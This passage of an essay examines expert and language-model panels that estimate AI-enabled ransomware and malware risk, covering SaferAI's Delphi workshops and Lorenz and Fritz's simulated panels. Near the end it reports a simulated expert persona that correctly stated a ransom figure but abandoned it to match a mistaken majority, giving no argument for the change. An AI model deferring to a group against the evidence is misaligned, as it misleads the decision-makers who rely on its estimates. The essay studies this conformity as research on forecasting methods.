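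Two panels answered separately, and both gave higher estimates for harder tasks. But panel B's final estimates were lower than panel A's, and the panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. So whatever the right answers are, at least one panel must have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more. The gap resembles what Navajas and colleagues saw in Buenos Aires, where discussion made answers more similar within groups but more different between them. It could equally reflect who was on each panel. If SaferAI had run only panel A, nobody would have known how much the result depended on its members.

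The experts also noticed a flaw in the materials, which ordered the tasks by how long the fastest human team had needed for each. They pointed out that one puzzle had taken people a long time without being technically hard. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* calls the study a "preliminary demonstration" and suggests larger panels, longer discussions and more rounds.

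### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went from one step to a whole crime. They calculate the harm it causes in a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

and split the chance of success into the steps that an attacker has to complete. The experts estimated each step on the assumption that the attacker had completed the one before.

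SaferAI built nine such models, for crimes ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, but had human experts estimate the effect of AI for only one. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. The nine first wrote their estimates and reasons privately, in their own time. They then met in an online workshop, where superforecasters led a discussion of the points of disagreement. Afterwards, the experts revised their answers privately.

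Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of the four numbers described above, so the two rounds required 400 numbers as well as the written reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the work at up to a month of part-time effort for one model. To save time, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

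The workload still seems to have been too heavy. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later analysed the worksheets and found that the experts had left 13% of the spaces for reasons blank. (Tobias Lorenz is not the Lorenz who ran the experiment with Zürich students.) One expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. Another gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, which would mean that AI hindered the criminals. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert had overlooked the starting value. In a panel of nine, such a mistake affects a ninth of the result.

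### Where the experts differed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, as Murray and colleagues point out, whereas an expert can say that AI will multiply the number of criminals by 50.

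An expert's uncertainty about a quantity can also raise the estimate itself. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers, and for quantities the mean of that curve is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest values the curve allows. If an expert's best guess is 10 attackers and the curve runs from 5 to 105, the mean is (5 + 40 + 105) ÷ 6, or 25. To combine the panel, a computer repeatedly picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplies them. The average harm that results is higher than at least three quarters of the individual draws, so it depends heavily on a few very bad outcomes. A policymaker needs the median as well, as with the Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophe.

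Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The rank correlation was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. They suggest that an expert with a low correlation may be overconfident or underconfident. That interpretation assumes everyone has the same information. Someone who has negotiated with ransomware gangs may be certain of an estimate far from the average, and may be right. Using this measure to judge panel members would reward them for deferring to the group, which private estimates are meant to prevent.

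The workshop seems to have brought the experts closer together. Lorenz and Fritz report that disagreement on the panel fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 before the discussion to 0.55 afterwards, though they don't define the measure. Nobody can say whether the experts became more accurate, because the quantities they estimated depend on AI abilities that criminals didn't yet have. The study also had no group that revised its estimates without discussion.

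SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but the results show where these nine people disagreed. A follow-up study could start with the number of attackers, since more debate about the individual steps would change the total much less.

### Whether splitting the question helps

SaferAI favours small questions partly for practical reasons. Jakub Krys, who worked on the project, says that experts in the workshops found narrower questions easier to reason about and agree on. A single question about total damage makes an expert consider the number of criminals, their skills and the victims' defences all at once. Splitting that question also produces a better record, because outsiders can see which part of the estimate an expert would have to change.

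But Krys adds that combining the answers may undo any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. Suppose an attack has six steps, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the experts put every step at 60%. Each estimate is only ten percentage points too high, but the estimate for the whole attack is 4.7% (0.6⁶), about three times the true rate of 1.6% (0.5⁶). The errors would partly cancel out if the experts overestimated some steps and underestimated others, but people who share a view of how useful AI is to criminals will probably err in the same direction on every step.

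Experts may also picture different attacks. If one estimates the second step with a stolen password in mind and another is thinking of a software flaw, multiplying their answers describes an attack that nobody had imagined. The model also treats its parts as more separate than they are. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will presumably try, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that SaferAI doesn't measure this link.

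In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the annual damage would give a better estimate, especially if they knew more about an AI model than its benchmark scores. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to that approach. It asked a small group of experts and forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers do work that currently takes elite ones. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimates of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold. People can answer such a question in minutes instead of weeks, but when two of them disagree about how much the probability rises, their answers don't show why.

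An experiment could show which approach is more accurate for ordinary cybercrime. An organiser would randomly assign experts to estimate last year's losses from one type of attack, either directly or step by step, and compare both results with an insurer's unpublished figures. Until someone does this, the main argument for SaferAI's approach is that it records the experts' reasoning well. The claim that it is also more accurate is based on how easy the experts found the questions.

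SaferAI ran a small check on whether an expert can spot a wrong number in a model of this kind. It changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer without telling him about the changes. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and spotting an implausible number is easier than producing a correct one.

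### Language models in place of experts

Nine models of crime with about ten quantities each need thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can supply. SaferAI therefore also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate a panel of five experts. It gave the model descriptions of five people with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. For each person, it prompted the model to analyse the task, propose a range, check the range for overconfidence and give a final estimate. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The simulated panel answered only once, because SaferAI found that a second round made little difference. The panel was therefore a statistical group, whose members could not influence one another.

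Murray and colleagues compared the simulated panel with the nine people on the ransomware model. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

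For some quantities, the simulated experts also gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, a mistake that almost none of the human experts made. SaferAI had told the model to assume that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. As a possible explanation for the difference, SaferAI notes that the human experts saw all the tasks together and may have made their estimates rise steadily for the sake of neatness.

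Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller imitation of Delphi. Their five simulated experts included a specialist in defending networks, an analyst of malicious software and a compliance officer. Each gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the language model acted as mediator and wrote a neutral summary of the estimates, the areas of agreement and the arguments on each side, without naming anyone or recommending a value. The simulated experts then received the summary and revised or confirmed their estimates, and the panel's answer was the average of these second-round estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran these panels with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Repeating the whole ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

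The personas may matter less than they appear to. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with identical superforecasters, the panel's average answers to the malware question changed by only 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They concluded that the results came mostly from the structure of Delphi. But the comparison varied only the personas, so it is equally consistent with the underlying language model determining the answer, whoever it is told to imitate.

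If so, five simulated experts provide little more information than one. By the formula in the section on surveys, five answers whose errors correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent answers. The 0.9 is a guess, but panellists that share all their training data are very unlikely to be independent.

### What a correlation of 0.9 shows

Lorenz and Fritz could not check their simulated panels' estimates of future ransomware damage, so they tested the panels on published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the systems. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, the correlations between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. In a revised version with newer data, they ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

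These correlations are high, but a correlation only shows whether high estimates go with high scores. A panel that answered 10%, 20% and 30% when the truth was 40%, 50% and 60% would have a perfect correlation even though every estimate was 30 percentage points too low. The average errors, which are more informative, were also small, at 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1 on Cybench.

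The test was also easier than it sounds on one of the benchmarks, BountyBench, which has three types of task. AI systems score far higher on repairing flaws than on finding them, so averaging the other systems' scores on the same type of task gives a correlation of 0.79 with the hidden scores. On the other two benchmarks, the simple average necessarily had a correlation of −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest and hiding a low one raises it, so beating the average there proves very little.

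Better evidence comes from varying the information given to the panel. On Cybench, the correlation rose from about zero when the systems were anonymous to more than 0.85 when the panel had the systems' names and descriptions. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for scores without giving them any others for comparison, the errors were about three to four times larger, so the panels were evidently using the information they received rather than only recalling scores from their training data.

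All these tests used a single round without the mediator, so they show that the language models can estimate benchmark scores but not whether exchanging reasons improves the estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz present the tests as necessary conditions for trusting a panel. A panel that passes may still be wrong about real attacks, which depend on how defenders respond and how criminals choose their victims. Their own results illustrate the problem. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were almost equally good at estimating benchmark scores. The table shows the median final estimates from GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1 and SaferAI's nine experts for two quantities in the ransomware model if AI could solve the hardest task.

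| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's figures imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. A test on which the two models perform equally well can't show which of them, if either, is right. The short-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had the same limitation.

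Whether a simulated panel gives higher or lower estimates than human experts also depends on the model. SaferAI's simulated panel, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, while Lorenz and Fritz's panel, which used Opus 4.1, gave much higher ones. A company that wanted a reassuring estimate could choose a language model that tends to give low ones, just as an organiser could choose human experts who do.

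### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their simulated panels the malware question from SaferAI's first study. GPT-5.1's answers differed from human panel A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, less than the 16.6 points between the two human panels, so they differed from panel B's by at least 11.6 points. Opus 4.1's answers differed from panel A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. The simulated panels therefore gave answers that a panel of human experts might have given, but the same would be true of any answers close to either human panel's, even though those two panels disagreed.

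Even close agreement with every human panel would show that simulated experts are accurate only if the human experts were right. Language models learn from what experts have written, so they may have learned the experts' mistakes too. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using simulated panels to complement human experts, for example by filling in the less important parts of a model or updating an old study. In one test, they used a simulated panel to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, and gave it measurements made since then. Its median estimates fell by about 20%, though Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this was the right amount.

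The written reasons also need to be read with care. The explanations from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 for the number of attackers listed the same limits, such as law enforcement and the size of the market, so they don't show why one estimate was six times the other. Across the whole ransomware exercise, Lorenz and Fritz classified 1,862 human and simulated explanations by the kinds of reasoning they contained. The kinds of reasoning accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the estimates, beyond what the panel and the question already explained. Someone auditing a simulated panel may therefore find a reason for every estimate and still not learn how the estimates were produced.

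### An outlier on the simulated panel

A language model's estimates can move towards the majority's even though it has no career to protect. The clearest case is the question about the average ransom. The worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. SaferAI wanted the first figure as the starting point, and the human experts used it. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas instead started from $165,000, the average over all victims (0.30 × $550,000).

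In the Opus 4.1 panel, the persona that had read the question correctly put the ransom at $575,000 for the least capable AI. The other four estimated between $170,000 and $180,000. The mediator's summary gave the lowest, average and highest estimates and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. In the second round, that persona lowered its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward."

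The arrangement is much like Asch's, with one persona giving the correct answer and a majority sharing a mistake. If the other four estimates had stayed the same, this persona's revision would have lowered the panel's average from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the right starting point. The persona gave no argument about ransoms for the change, only that its estimate was different. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The misunderstanding survived the exchange in both panels because the mediator reported the numbers but not the calculation behind them. A live discussion might have exposed it quickly.

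Other results suggest the same. Lorenz and Fritz report that a gap of 2.4 percentage points between personas shrank to 0.5 after mediation. They also report that 46% of GPT-5.1's explanations and 50% of Opus 4.1's cited the group's average or feedback, compared with 0.6% of the human experts'. These percentages cover both rounds, and only the second round had any feedback to cite, so nearly every second-round explanation from the simulated panels must have mentioned it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the prompt had just shown the models a summary and asked them to respond to it, while the people had been in a workshop. A model could also mention the average without moving its estimate towards it.

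The mistake disappeared when the question was reworded to define the ransom as the amount paid by victims who do pay. All ten simulated experts then gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. An organiser could use a simulated panel in this way to find ambiguous questions before putting them to busy human experts.

Simulated panels are also a cheap way to study conformity. A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, which a human panellist can't do. Researchers could give it an accurate summary of the other estimates in some runs, a summary with invented numbers in others, and no summary in the rest. Comparing the runs would show how much the numbers alone change the model's estimates, though the effect on people might be larger or smaller.
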